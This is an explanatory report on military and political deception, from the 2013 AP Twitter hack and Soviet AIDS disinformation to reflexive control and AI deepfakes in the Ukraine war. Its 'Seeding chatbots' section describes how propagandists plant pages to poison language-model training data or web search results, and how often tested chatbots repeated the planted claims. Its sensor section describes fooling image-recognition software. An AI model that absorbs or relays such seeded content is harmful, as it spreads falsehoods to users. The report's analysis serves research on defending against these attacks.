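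On 23 April 2013, the Syrian Electronic Army, hackers who supported President Bashar al-Assad in Syria's civil war, used a stolen password to take over the Twitter account of the Associated Press (AP), the American news agency. Nextgov's *Hacked AP Twitter feed purporting White House explosions implodes financial markets* (2013) quotes an AP reporter who said that staff had received "an impressively disguised phishing email" less than an hour before. At 1:07 p.m. the hackers tweeted that there had been two explosions at the White House and that Barack Obama was injured. The news was plausible because bombs had gone off at the Boston Marathon a week earlier, and it came from an account that nearly two million followers relied on for such reports.

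Share prices fell at once. DW's *Hoax AP tweet causes panic* puts the drop in the Dow Jones index at 0.9 per cent, and Al Arabiya's *Pro-Assad hackers infiltrate The Associated Press, cause chaos* (2013) puts the loss in the value of US shares at $136.5 billion. Prices recovered almost as quickly, so most of this loss was only on paper, though anyone who sold at the bottom lost money. Some of the sellers were probably computer programs that scan the news and trade automatically.

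The deception lasted only minutes because it was easy to check. AP employees disclosed the breach within ten minutes, according to ABC News' *AP Twitter Hacked, Sends False Tweet of Explosions at White House* (2013), and Twitter suspended the account after 15 minutes and about 4,000 retweets. The White House press secretary told reporters that the president was fine. The report had also never appeared on AP's news wire, where subscribers could have checked for it. As Jones's lemma would predict, hackers who controlled one channel could not sustain a story that several others contradicted. But traders who took the time to check those other channels risked selling after everyone else.

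It is unclear what the hackers wanted Americans to do. In a statement, they boasted that the tweet had "created some chaos in the United States" (quoted in the Los Angeles Times, *Fake AP tweet latest hacking claimed by pro-Assad ‘army’*, 2013). They may have wanted publicity more than to influence any particular decision.

### Laundering a story

Information laundering means passing a story through a series of publishers or speakers until its origin is lost. Each cites the previous one, and the audience judges the story by whoever told it last. Laundering is slower than hijacking an account, but a single correction cannot stop it.

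The Soviet Union used laundering as one of its "active measures", the KGB's name for covert operations to influence foreign publics and governments. These operations also included forgeries, front organisations and incitement to violence. *Operation INFEKTION* (Boghardt, 2010) describes their basic goal as weakening the country's opponents, above all the United States, and creating favourable conditions for Soviet policy.

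In July 1983, Patriot, an Indian newspaper with Soviet funding, printed an anonymous letter claiming that American military scientists had created AIDS at Fort Detrick, Maryland. The letter added that the research would soon move to Pakistan, India's rival. East Carolina University's *Operation Denver* (2023) explains that the KGB hoped to turn Indians against the United States through fear of the disease. The letter had little effect, and the KGB did not try again for two years.

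By 1985 AIDS was frightening people around the world, and the KGB returned to the story. In September it sent its Bulgarian counterpart a cable about the new campaign. The stated goal, quoted in History News Network's *Lessons From Operation 'Denver,' the KGB’s Massive AIDS Disinformation Campaign*, was "to create a favorable opinion for us abroad" by blaming the disease on secret American experiments with biological weapons. The following month the Soviet weekly Literaturnaya Gazeta repeated the claim and cited Patriot as its source. To readers, the weekly appeared to be reporting an Indian newspaper's discovery, but the KGB was behind both articles.

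Jakob Segal, a retired biologist in East Berlin, gave the accusation a scientific form by arguing that the virus was an artificial combination of two others. He seems to have believed his theory. A brochure containing it reached delegates at a summit of non-aligned countries in Harare in 1986, and Britain's Sunday Express then took up the story. In a memo quoted by Spid.Center, the KGB noted with pleasure that several "bourgeois" papers had done so "without our pushing", and that the Sunday Express had made the story more credible. British readers had no reason to suspect a conservative newspaper of helping Moscow, and its journalists probably did not know they were doing so.

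American officials traced the articles back from one newspaper to the next and publicised what they found. Soviet leaders began to disown the campaign in 1987, when they wanted better relations with Washington. In 1992 Yevgeny Primakov, then head of Russia's foreign intelligence service, admitted the KGB's role, according to Grey Dynamics' *Disinformation Campaigns in Russia*. In an American survey that year, 15 per cent of respondents still thought it definitely or probably true that a government laboratory had deliberately created the virus. The KGB's campaign does not explain all of this belief, because some Americans had other reasons to distrust government doctors. Public health officials had left Black men in Tuskegee, Alabama, untreated for syphilis for decades to study the disease.

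False details about the campaign itself spread in much the same way. The Wilson Center's *Operation “Denver”* shows that the Stasi, the East German secret police, codenamed the campaign "Denver", and that the cable used as the main proof came from the KGB. Most accounts call the campaign "Operation Infektion" and attribute the cable to the Stasi. How much the Stasi contributed remains uncertain.

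### Posing as one of the audience

The Internet Research Agency, a company in St Petersburg financed by the businessman Yevgeny Prigozhin, employed Russians to pose as Americans online. Its staff ran Facebook pages such as "Heart of Texas", for Texans who wanted to secede, and "United Muslims of America". The pages attracted hundreds of thousands of followers with jokes, grievances and expressions of local or religious pride. Followers trusted the pages because they seemed to be run by fellow Americans who shared their opinions, and had no reason to ask who funded them.

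In May 2016 the first page advertised a protest against "Islamization" outside an Islamic centre in Houston, and the second advertised a rally in support of the centre at the same time and place. Dozens of real Texans came and shouted at each other across the street. Senator Richard Burr, who led the Senate's investigation of Russian interference, said that promoting both events cost about $200. Journalists had described the agency's work by 2015, partly with the help of a former employee, and Facebook identified many of its American accounts in 2017. Although the agency managed to draw people to protests, researchers have found little sign that its posts changed how Americans voted.

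In 2014, Islamic State supporters could install an app, Dawn of Glad Tidings, that posted the group's messages from their own Twitter accounts. The researcher J. M. Berger counted almost 40,000 tweets in one day as the group's fighters entered the Iraqi city of Mosul. The accounts belonged to real people, but the number of tweets exaggerated how many people had independently decided to post.

The US military's campaign against Chinese vaccines in the Philippines also used invented people. Interaksyon's *Pentagon ran secret anti-vax campaign to undermine China during pandemic* (2024), a republication of the Reuters investigation, describes how US officials feared that China was gaining influence by sending medical aid during the COVID-19 pandemic. Reuters identified at least 300 accounts on X, formerly Twitter, that matched the operation. Posing as Filipinos, they attacked the quality of Chinese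 face masks and test kits, and then of Sinovac, the first vaccine available in the country. The false identities made criticism from a rival government look like the concerns of people who might have to take the vaccine themselves.

Joel Schectman, one of the Reuters reporters, told Democracy Now! that the effect of these posts was impossible to measure, but that distrust of Sinovac was "incredibly harmful" when Filipinos could get no other vaccine. Many were already wary of vaccines, which makes it hard to tell how many refused because of the campaign and made its message more dangerous.

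The Diplomat's *Philippine DOH Wants Answers on US ‘Anti-Vax’ Influence Campaign* (2024) reported that the Philippine health department sought an investigation after the story appeared in June 2024. A Senate committee also held a hearing. The Express Tribune describes a 25 June document in which the Pentagon conceded "some missteps" and called the campaign "misaligned with our priorities". The campaign was meant to reduce China's influence, but it put Filipinos at medical risk.

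### Reflexive control

Soviet theorists tried to make a science of manipulating an opponent's reasoning. Vladimir Lefebvre, a psychologist and mathematician, developed the theory of reflexive control in the 1960s. *Russia's Reflexive Control Theory and the Military* (Thomas, 2004) quotes his definition, in which one enemy passes to another "the reasons or bases for making decisions". The opponent believes the decision is his own, but he reasons from premises that the other side has chosen.

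The "reflex" in reflexive control is one side's imitation of the other's reasoning. Colonel S. Leonenko, a Russian military writer, ranked it by degrees. Suppose an attacker can take a good northern road or a poor southern one. With a reflex of degree zero, he ignores the defender and takes the good road. At degree one, he considers where the defender usually keeps troops and avoids them. At degree two, he works out that the defender expects him on the good road and will guard it, so he goes south. To exercise reflexive control, he must also influence the defender's calculation, for example by repairing the northern road where enemy scouts will see the work.

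To do this he has to understand the opponent's "filter", the knowledge, habits and beliefs that help a commander separate useful information from useless. Major General M. D. Ionov listed four ways to act on it. A commander can apply pressure through threats or shows of force, present false information, interfere with the enemy's decision-making procedure, or change the time he has to decide. Ionov's examples of interference include publishing a deliberately distorted doctrine for the enemy to study. Only some of this is deception in the American sense. An ultimatum backed by real tanks can give an opponent a reason to retreat without misleading him.

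A story from Moscow in October 1993 shows how the method is supposed to work. Members of parliament who opposed President Boris Yeltsin had occupied the parliament building, with a large crowd of supporters outside. Kamphuis, a Dutch army major, says police let protesters overrun a communications post, which gave them access to secure radio channels. The authorities then broadcast a fake conversation between two officials about storming the building and getting "the Chechen", meaning the speaker of parliament, Ruslan Khasbulatov. Within minutes, Khasbulatov and others urged the crowd to seize the television centre, which gave the security forces legal grounds to act against them. The protesters trusted the channel because they thought they had captured it. But the besieged leaders might have sent the excited crowd to the television centre anyway.

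Analysts disagree about how far present-day Russia uses the theory. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research organisation, argues that the Kremlin's main effort is to shape opponents' decisions, because this can achieve what its physical strength cannot. In *No Water's Edge*, Wilde and Sherman (2023) doubt that Russia has a unified theory of information warfare and see such warfare mainly as an extension of the regime's concern for its own survival. The term itself may also be out of date. Kamphuis cites the British analyst Keir Giles, who found that Russian sources had at least partly replaced it with "perception management", but sides with Thomas, who considers control and management different things. He argues that the Soviet idea is older than the Western one, but this does not answer Giles, since an old term can still fall out of use. Kamphuis does not read Russian and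 relies on Thomas for the original literature.

Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014 is the main test case for reflexive control. Soldiers without insignia took over the peninsula while Moscow denied that they were Russian and massed troops elsewhere on Ukraine's border. Kamphuis concludes that Russia used reflexive control to persuade Kyiv and NATO that restraint was their best option. Saíz Lasheras (2025), in *El Reflexive Control, entre la leyenda y la realidad*, objects that Western writers have bundled the theory with "hybrid war" and the "Gerasimov doctrine", a supposed Russian master plan. Mark Galeotti, the analyst who coined the latter term, apologised in 2018 for naming something that did not exist. Saíz Lasheras also cites several scholars who deny that Russia used reflexive control in Crimea. He calls Ukraine's 2014 revolution a coup, so his reading of the conflict needs caution,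 but his criticism of the labels does not depend on that reading.

The Institute for the Study of War's earlier report, *Putin's Information Warfare In Ukraine*, partly supports the sceptics. It argues that Russia did use reflexive control, but mainly to persuade Western leaders to stay out of the conflict, as most of them already wanted to do. This fits Magruder's principle that it is easier to reinforce a belief than to change it. As with Hitler's divisions in Norway, it is hard to show that the deception affected the decision, because the leaders might have stayed out anyway. Russia plainly deceived people about the soldiers in Crimea. To show reflexive control as well, an analyst would need evidence that Moscow planned for a particular Western or Ukrainian decision and that the false premises helped to produce it.

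Russians have applied the label just as freely to their opponents. Some consider Ronald Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to shoot down nuclear missiles from space, a masterpiece of American reflexive control that tricked the Soviet Union into ruinous spending. Thomas also reports that a Russian colonel, Andrei Demurenko, considered the 1995 shelling of a Sarajevo market an example, staged to mislead decision makers about what had happened. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia later found that Bosnian Serb forces had fired the shell. Wilde and Sherman see such suspicion as a natural product of the theory, because officials who believe they can secretly direct an opponent's choices tend to assume the opponent is doing the same to them.

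### China's three warfares

China's "three warfares" are more clearly official, since the People's Liberation Army wrote them into its regulations for political work in 2003. Public opinion warfare uses the media to win support at home and abroad. Psychological warfare tries to weaken opponents' will or disrupt their decisions. Legal warfare uses laws and legal arguments to make China's actions look legitimate and its opponents' actions unlawful. Chinese planners intend the three to reinforce one another, in peacetime as well as in war.

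Foreign analysts often cite the air defence identification zone that China declared over the East China Sea in November 2013, which covered islands that Japan administers and China claims. China published rules requiring aircraft to report their flight plans, told the world's media that many countries had similar zones, and warned that its armed forces might take "defensive emergency measures" against aircraft that did not comply. The notice looked like the routine safety instructions that airlines follow every day, which pilots have good reason to obey without first settling who owns the islands.

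Governments and airlines responded to the notice differently. The United States flew two B-52 bombers through the zone within days without informing China, but said it expected American airlines to follow such notices. Japan's two largest airlines began filing flight plans with China, but stopped when the Japanese government asked them to. The notice was genuine and openly issued by China, yet each flight plan an airline filed could serve as evidence that others accepted China's authority over the area.

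## What does generative AI change in deception?

Captain Hall had a whole fake edition of the Daily Mail printed in 1916 to plant one false report. Sefton Delmer's radio stations needed performers, a studio and transmitters. Generative AI would have made the newspaper page and the voices much cheaper to produce. But Hall would still have needed to know that German intelligence read the British press in the Netherlands, and Delmer would still have needed an audience of German soldiers. The technology mainly lowers the cost of false evidence. Access to a channel the target trusts and knowledge of what the target already believes are about as scarce as before.

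### The elements of a deception

A language model can draft twenty versions of a deception story in the style of an enemy intelligence estimate, and can play an enemy analyst who looks for holes in them. But writing the story was never the hardest part. The planner needs to know what one particular commander privately expects, and a model works mostly from public text. *The Future of Deception in War* (Ryan and Singer, 2025) cites Ukraine's 2024 attack into Russia's Kursk region as a recent use of Magruder's principle, which is to reinforce what the enemy already believes. Before the attack, Ukraine encouraged both the Russians and its own allies to keep believing it could not mount a large offensive. To do that, the Ukrainians had to know what the Russians already thought.

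Generative AI saves deceivers the most work in fabricating evidence. *Threats and Opportunities in AI-generated Images for Armed Forces* (Meier, 2025), a report for Switzerland's Cyber-Defence Campus, compares generated pictures with photographs. A photographer needs equipment, a scene and decent light, while an image generator turns a written description into a picture within seconds. Propagandists have often reused old photographs, which investigators can trace with a reverse image search, but a generated picture has no original to find.

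Meier discusses generated pictures of HIMARS, an American truck-mounted rocket launcher. An army could use them to suggest that it has launchers where there are none, or more launchers than it owns. A wrong number of axles can reveal that such a picture is fake, and in 2025 a person still had to check each result by eye. Image generators have improved since then, but a picture leaves no tyre tracks and gives off no heat. The Allies built dummy landing craft in 1944 because German aircraft might photograph the harbours, and an enemy with drones can check a stretch of road in the same way. Generated evidence can reach an enemy only through channels that carry files or sound, such as social media, news sites and telephones.

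It has also become easy to invent people to spread the evidence, but it is still hard to get anyone to listen to them. Meier lists gaining access to the platforms and building credible personas with enough reach among the remaining obstacles. Voice cloning does add a new capability, letting a deceiver hold a conversation as an officer the target knows. The deceiver still has to get onto the right telephone line or radio net, and a suspicious listener can hang up and call back.

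AI lets a forger react to events faster. He can also wait longer before releasing a forgery, which suits the sequencing rule and leaves the target less time to check it. But AI hardly changes how long the target takes to process the forgery. A photograph made in ten seconds may take a day to pass through an intelligence staff to the general it is meant to deceive, and it has to withstand scrutiny throughout. Operation Fortitude had to keep the Germans deceived for weeks after the Normandy landings, and faster forgery would have done little to help with that.

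Generative AI gives the organisers of influence operations better feedback. They can release several versions of a message, see which spreads, and have software summarise the replies in many languages. These methods measure attention better than belief. The planner of a military deception learns very little from them, since enemy commanders do not post their conclusions online, and still needs a source as close to the enemy's headquarters as Ultra was.

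Generative AI makes secrecy easier in some ways and harder in others. A forger who works alone needs no printers, actors or translators who might talk, but prompts typed into a commercial service can leave a record with the company that runs it. Running the software on the forger's own computer avoids this but brings other risks. Meier mentions that hackers used a malicious extension for ComfyUI, a popular interface for the image generator Stable Diffusion, to steal login details. Forgeries also do not hide real military divisions. Ryan and Singer point out that anyone willing to pay can now see most of the Earth's surface from space, and AI helps analysts search what the satellites collect.

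### How many checks must a forgery survive?

Jones's lemma can be used to estimate roughly how much better forgeries help a deceiver. Suppose, for illustration, that a target can check a forged report through four independent channels, each with a 20 per cent chance of exposing it. The chance that the forgery survives all four is 0.8⁴, or 41 per cent, so the chance that at least one exposes it is 59 per cent. If AI improves the forgery until each channel has only a 5 per cent chance of exposing it, the overall chance of exposure falls to 19 per cent. The target would then need 17 or 18 channels to get back to about 59 per cent.

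AI is unlikely to help equally in every channel. If the four channels are a news site, a social media feed, a radar and a spy, generated media might cut the risk of exposure to 5 per cent in each of the first two and leave it at 20 per cent in each of the others. The overall chance of exposure would then be 42 per cent.

Real channels are also not independent. Four newspapers may print the same agency report, and two intelligence services may buy pictures from the same satellite company. If all four channels repeat one source, the forgery has to pass only one check, and its chance of exposure is 20 per cent even without AI. The German staff officer who matched a radio fix with a spy's report in 1944 had this problem. Dependence can also hurt the deceiver, because once one channel exposes a fake, analysts recheck everything that agreed with it. The target gains more from one extra channel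 with its own camera or agent than from several that repeat someone else's report.

### Ambiguity or misdirection?

Synthetic media looks better suited to ambiguity deception than to misdirection. Each extra threat used to require more signals and dummy equipment, but where the evidence consists of pictures and text, extra alternatives now take very little effort to create. Misdirection requires nearly every channel the target consults to support the story or carry no information about it, and AI gives the deceiver no control over channels that contradict the story.

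Meier suggests that an army could release masses of generated images to overload enemy analysts who collect open-source intelligence (intelligence from publicly available material), or to bury a genuine photograph that revealed the position of an air defence battery. Meier thinks both tactics become practical once software can judge the quality of the images, because human checking limits how many an army can produce.

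Noise is different from ambiguity, though, because an extra threat helps the attacker only if it is believable. A defender who suspects that half the pictures in a social media feed are fake may stop using it and rely on his own drones and radar, which the deceiver controls less, and he could end up better informed. The deceiver also can't use the discredited feed later to plant one decisive falsehood. Axelrod described the same problem with double agents, but here many deceivers share the channel and any of them can use up its credibility.

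Misdirection by forgery is still practical when the target half expects the false report and must act before checking it. The hackers who seized the AP's Twitter account in 2013 needed only one sentence and a few minutes. On balance, synthetic media probably favours ambiguity over misdirection, but the argument for this is based on costs rather than on a count of operations like Whaley's.

### What propagandists use it for

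People who make political content for a living seem to use AI more to persuade and save labour than to deceive. *Generative Propaganda* (Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 72 people in Taiwan and India around the 2024 national elections. In Taiwan, the interviewees were fact-checkers, journalists, officials and others who try to counter manipulation. In India, they also included influencers, political consultants and advertisers who create content themselves.

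The study sorts AI portrayals of politicians by whether the use of AI is obvious or hidden and whether the portrayal flatters or attacks. It uses "deepfake" only for hidden attacks, which is narrower than the usual meaning. The fact-checkers had expected to see mostly hidden attacks but saw few. Indian creators more often made flattering or mocking pictures that nobody would mistake for photographs. One consultant, Ritwick Shrivastav, deliberately made an image cartoonish because, he said, people who understood its message "do not care whether the image is real". Being open about using AI also protected creators from defamation suits and from losing clients.

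In Taiwan, the worry was the volume of posts before the election. Audrey Tang, the digital minister at the time, compared it to a denial-of-service attack, which swamps a website with requests until nobody can use it. After a government alert mistakenly reported a missile instead of a passing satellite, accounts published bursts of reworded posts to shape how people understood the event. Propagandists used to paste identical text from many accounts ("copypasta"), which fact-checkers could spot. AI now lets them word every post differently, which researchers call AIPasta. It also turns text into video and removes language errors. Taiwanese fact-checkers had often recognised foreign operations by mistakes in converting the mainland's simplified Chinese characters into the traditional ones used in Taiwan.

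Election campaigns are a poor guide to war in one respect, because an influencer with a reputation to protect has reasons to avoid fraud that an intelligence service lacks. Influencers who commit fraud also may not admit it in an interview. Daepp and colleagues interviewed no creators in Taiwan, so their study does not include the people behind foreign operations there. But one of the study's explanations for the scarcity of deepfakes should also apply to armies. A fake has to fit what its audience already finds plausible. Eve Chiu, who runs the Taiwan FactCheck Center, could tell without software that a video of an American legislator backing a Taiwanese party was fake, because the American news would have widely reported real remarks of that kind.

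Cho and Yoon (2026), in *Amplification to Synthesis*, looked for signs of AI in posts on X. They compared about seven hours around a presidential debate in 2016 with the same hours around one in 2024. Original posts rose from 59 to 93 per cent of the total, and retweets fell from 40 per cent to almost none. They also grouped posts by meaning and compared their wording with the Jaccard score, which is the number of distinct words two posts share divided by the number of distinct words across both, so two posts that use the same words score 1. The average fell from 0.99 to 0.27, so in 2024 the accounts were making the same points in different words, as AIPasta would.

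Ordinary people also put the same message in different words. The 1,063 posts from 2016 came from accounts that Twitter had linked to a Russian influence operation, but the 132,923 posts from 2024 came from a general collection about the election, and nothing ties them to any operation. One large group of the 2024 posts reported that Taylor Swift had endorsed Kamala Harris, which thousands of users would naturally have put in their own words. The score for 2016 was close to 1 largely because retweets are copies, and the 2024 set may have almost no retweets because of how researchers gathered the posts. Cho and Yoon acknowledge that they collected the two sets differently, and they do not attribute the change to AI. They compare Russian trolls with the general public, so their results show little about how influence operations have changed.

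### Machines that read the evidence

In 1944 a human analyst decided what an intercepted signal meant. Software now does some of this work, so a deceiver must also get past the software. A 2022 US Marine Corps publication, quoted by Ryan and Singer, says deception may aim at "the human mind, the machine the human relies on, or both".

Recognition software learns from labelled examples which patterns of pixels usually go with a tank or a lorry, then scores new pictures by their resemblance to those patterns. A deceiver can build a decoy with the features that the software associates with a tank, or change a real tank's appearance so that its score drops, even though a person would still recognise it. The second method may be more valuable where software selects which few of many thousands of pictures an analyst will look at, because the analyst would not see a tank that the software had missed.

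Changes to an image file that are too small for a person to notice can make a recognition program misclassify it, but altering the file requires access to the enemy's data. A pattern painted on a vehicle instead has to work from many distances and angles, in sun and rain, and against heat sensors as well as cameras. The deceiver also seldom knows which program the enemy uses. If it is a commercial product, he can buy a copy and practise on it, which gives him better feedback than most deceivers of human analysts get. A trick that works on one copy will probably work on all of them until the next update.

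Most deception of sensors in Ukraine is simpler. Ryan and Singer describe how Russia sends dozens of decoy drones on most nights to overwhelm Ukraine's air defences and confuse the people deciding which targets are real. This is ambiguity deception with physical objects. In December 2024, near the village of Lyptsi, Ukrainian drones dropped loudspeakers behind Russian lines to play recorded voices and make it seem that soldiers were there. Ukraine then attacked elsewhere with an all-robot force. Software could have generated the voices, but the Ukrainians still had to place the loudspeakers. Ryan and Singer also expect 3D printers to mass-produce dummy radio and radar emitters.

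Forged satellite imagery could deceive both people and software. Researchers have generated satellite images of Scotland from map data, and Meier describes a 2025 system, Text2Earth, that can generate images of anywhere on the globe and add infrastructure to existing ones. In his hypothetical scenario, an intruder slips forged images into a commercial satellite company's supply so that its military customers underestimate the enemy's strength in one area and attack there. Customers could check the images against those from a second supplier or from the next satellite to pass overhead. The forgery would be most likely to fool military staff in a hurry or a public with no other images for comparison.

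### Seeding chatbots

Chatbots read evidence for a much larger audience. A false page can influence their answers by entering a model's training data or by turning up when a chatbot searches the web to answer a question. Researchers call deliberate attempts to exploit either route "LLM grooming" (LLM stands for "large language model").

The best-known suspected case is the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish Russian state media and pro-government blogs. Ridl summarises an investigation by the American Sunlight Project, a research group, which found that the sites published about three million articles a year but had almost no readers. It concluded that the articles were meant for machines. This is plausible, but the group inferred the purpose from the lack of readers, and a contractor paid by the article would also have produced many articles that few people read. The commander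 of Ukraine's drone forces has nonetheless warned that Russia was flooding chatbots with millions of fake articles, as Mukhina (2026) reported in *How one invented claim becomes a chatbot's confident answer in cognitive warfare*. Boliński (2026), in *Kreml, Hasbara i chatboty*, accuses Israeli content operations of feeding chatbots as well.

Estimates of how often seeding works vary widely. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that chatbots repeated the network's falsehoods in 33 per cent of answers. NewsGuard had tested ten chatbots with 15 false stories, according to The Decoder. *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a study in the Harvard Kennedy School's Misinformation Review, criticises NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of questions and for counting answers in which the chatbot had flagged a claim as disinformation.

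The Harvard journal's study put 13 questions to four chatbots in April 2025, repeating them from two countries, and collected 416 answers. Only 21 answers, or 5 per cent, supported a false claim. Links to Pravda sites appeared in 34 answers, but only four of those used the links to support the falsehood. All 34 came from very specific questions on subjects that reputable media had not covered. The study therefore attributes the problem to "data voids", topics on which a search finds little except unreliable pages, and found little evidence of grooming.

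The two explanations are more compatible than the study suggests. A propagandist who invents an event creates a data void, because nobody else has written about it, and he can then fill it with his own pages. If chatbots cite Pravda only on obscure subjects, the reason may be that seeding works on those subjects.

*Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), from the Global Disinformation Index, tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on contested or false claims that appeared on pro-Kremlin sites and almost nowhere else. Each model gave 128 answers. Both repeated the claim in about 70 per cent of their answers, but often with a warning or a rebuttal. Claude presented it as true in about a fifth of all its answers and Mistral in about a third. Asked eight times whether Russia had captured the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which it had not, Mistral gave answers ranging from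 no evidence of a capture to a plain yes. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and added that it had found no independent confirmation.

These shares are still well above 5 per cent, and the choice of subjects does not fully explain the gap, since ten of the 13 questions in the earlier study were also narrow. The studies also tested different models, and a claim about last month's fighting may be harder to check than an older story about biological laboratories. A third test gave a result in between. The British think tank Demos analysed 3,000 answers about claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a fake human rights group founded by Yevgeny Prigozhin, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026). Nilsson-Julien's *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026) reports that 16.6 per cent of answers endorsed the claims or treated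 them as a legitimate part of the debate. A further 30.9 per cent did not disclose that the source was under sanctions, and 52 per cent rejected or debunked the claims. OpenAI replied that it had since retired the model tested, and that only developers had been able to use it.

Blocking known propaganda sites does not always keep false claims out of AI answers. When GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude, the number of answers with those sites in their search results fell from 30 of 34 to one. But 10 answers still agreed with the false claim, compared with 13 without the list, too few to show whether the list made a difference. The claims may already have spread to sites that were not on the list, as laundered stories do.

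It is harder to establish whether seeding reaches the training data. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers train on. The archive held 37 English-language Pravda articles in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later, though each monthly release contains roughly two billion items. To test whether a model had absorbed such material, DFRLab gave Llama 3.1, an older open model, the first sentence of a 2023 article by the Russian broadcaster RT about American "biolabs" in Ukraine. The model completed the article almost word for word. Its training ended before most of the Pravda articles appeared, so the test could not show whether models absorb those too.

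Other propaganda did not reach the model's output. Common Crawl had stored nearly 10,000 pages from a site belonging to Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, but DFRLab could not get the model to reproduce any of them. Many sites built by Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public relations firms, load their text only in a browser, so the archive's software saved empty pages. Developers can also remove propaganda before training. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) reports that the developers of a multilingual model excluded the Pravda network and other sites under EU sanctions.

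## How has AI-generated media been used in the war in Ukraine?

When Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, convincing AI video was still hard to make, but the technology has improved as the war has continued. *Deepfakes as digital propaganda* (2024) calls the war the first real-world example of AI video as a weapon. The early forgeries imitated presidents and were meant to make soldiers or civilians act immediately. By 2026, many of the forgeries that analysts documented had a smaller aim, such as showing a soldier with a flag in a village his army had not taken.

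### Two forged presidents

On 16 March 2022, three weeks into the invasion, hackers placed a video on the website of Ukraine 24, a Ukrainian television channel. In the video, which lasted about a minute, President Volodymyr Zelensky appeared to tell his soldiers to lay down their arms. The hackers also put a false surrender message in the channel's on-screen news ticker, and the video spread on social media. Like the Syrian Electronic Army in 2013, they used the credibility of a news organisation people already followed.

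Michigan Public (2022) reported that Ukrainian officials had been warning about manipulated videos for weeks before the Zelensky deepfake appeared, and that military intelligence had released a video about state-sponsored deepfakes earlier that month. Snopes' *Bad Deepfake of Zelenskyy Shared on Ukraine News Site in Reported Hack* (2022) quotes a denial that read, "Friends, we have repeatedly warned about this." Zelensky posted his own video, captioned "We are at home and defending Ukraine".

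John Scott-Railton, a researcher at the Citizen Lab in Toronto, told Fortune (2022) that the deepfake "wasn't convincing" and that Zelensky could respond quickly. The earlier warnings probably helped too, but we cannot tell from this case how much each of the three factors mattered, because all were present at once. Soldiers also had good reason to doubt a surrender order on a website, since such orders normally come from their officers.

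Pro-Kremlin channels on the messaging app Telegram called the apparent Zelenskyy deepfake a fake but boasted that it had still made some Ukrainian troops surrender, according to DFRLab's *AI tools usage for disinformation in the war in Ukraine* (2024). These channels had an interest in making that claim. The Decoder's *Possible Zelenskyy deepfake ridiculous yet historical* concluded that the video did no damage, but warned that a much better version would have taken only a few more hours.

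A few days later, a deepfake video showed Vladimir Putin announcing a surrender. Snopes' *Putin Deepfake Imagines Russian President Announcing Surrender* found that someone had made the clip by altering Putin's mouth in a genuine Kremlin video of 21 February. Serhii Sternenko, a Ukrainian who shared it on Twitter, admitted in his next tweet that it was fake and told the Russians to learn from its quality, which made it more a taunt than a deception.

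On 5 June 2023, hackers broke into radio and television broadcasts in Russian regions near the Ukrainian border and played a forged address by Putin. In it, he appeared to announce that Ukrainian troops had invaded three border regions, declare martial law there, order a general mobilisation and tell residents to evacuate deeper into Russia. The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, confirmed the hack and said that Putin had given no such address.

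The 2023 broadcast targeted civilians with a story that fitted what they already knew. Russians fighting on Ukraine's side had raided the Belgorod region two weeks earlier, and shelling had driven many people out of the border town of Shebekino. No mass evacuation followed the broadcast. Ukraine was the obvious beneficiary, but nobody has publicly established who was responsible. The British had tried a similar deception on German radio in 1945.

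### Generals, conscripts and lawmakers

In November 2023, pro-Kremlin forgers released three fake videos of General Valerii Zaluzhnyi, then Ukraine's commander-in-chief. DFRLab found the gestures and expressions awkward, but the videos clearly better than the Zelensky forgery. In them, Zaluzhnyi appeared to blame Zelensky for killing one of his aides and to warn that he might die early himself. The aide had died that month, when a grenade among his birthday presents exploded, and the press was already reporting friction between the general and the president. The videos contained no call to surrender, but they gave Ukrainians who already suspected a rift another reason to distrust their leaders.

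By late 2025, forgers were also making videos of invented soldiers. DW's *Fact check* (2025) examined a viral clip of a sobbing conscript who says he is 23 and on his way to the front at Chasiv Yar, although Ukraine does not conscript men under 25. According to Euromaidan Press, the news agency AFP documented AI-generated videos in the same month of Ukrainian soldiers surrendering around Pokrovsk, a city that Russia was then attacking. Such clips are harder to rebut than a forged video of President Zelensky, who could film a reply within hours. When the speaker is invented, nobody can come forward to deny the words, so fact-checkers have to find a mistake in the clip.

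LetsData, a firm that monitors disinformation, calls one version of this tactic "synthetic authoritative figures", meaning AI-generated characters who pose as members of groups that Ukrainians trust. According to Euromaidan Press, their apparent standing makes false statements seem more legitimate than they would in anonymous posts. The Internet Research Agency's staff similarly posed as Texans, but they could not show a face.

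Forgers were still impersonating real politicians in August 2026, when pro-Kremlin Telegram channels circulated deepfakes in which two Ukrainian lawmakers appeared to call for surrender and peace talks. NewsGuard, the company that had tested chatbots for Russian falsehoods, counted about 130,000 views in two weeks. The figure comes from *Pro-Kremlin deepfakes put surrender rhetoric in the mouths of Ukrainian lawmakers* (2026), a gen-ai.news summary of an article in The Decoder. That is a small audience in a country of tens of millions, and the count does not show how many viewers were Ukrainian or believed what they saw.

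### Flags over villages Russia had not taken

Journalists and governments follow the front line largely on maps drawn by independent analysts. These analysts rely heavily on geolocation, finding where a video was filmed by matching its buildings, roads and trees with satellite pictures. The front is often so unclear that analysts disagree even without forged videos. For April 2026, the Ukrainian group DeepState calculated that Russia had captured 141 square kilometres, while the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), an American research organisation, estimated that Russia had lost 116.

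Russian soldiers tried these methods before they had AI. *Russia Is Integrating AI Models into Its Cognitive Warfare Campaign Against Ukraine* (Institute for the Study of War, 2026) reports that since at least September 2025 they had been sneaking into places their army did not hold and filming themselves raising flags. Ukrainian officers say the soldiers come in pairs to film themselves on the edge of a village before Ukrainian troops kill them.

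With AI, a forger can show a soldier holding a flag in a village without sending anyone there, by using a video generator to add him to real footage of the village. Geolocating the video then gives the correct place because the village is genuine, and some bloggers even supply a map to help. Geolocation readily exposes old footage with a false caption, but it can make this kind of forgery look more credible.

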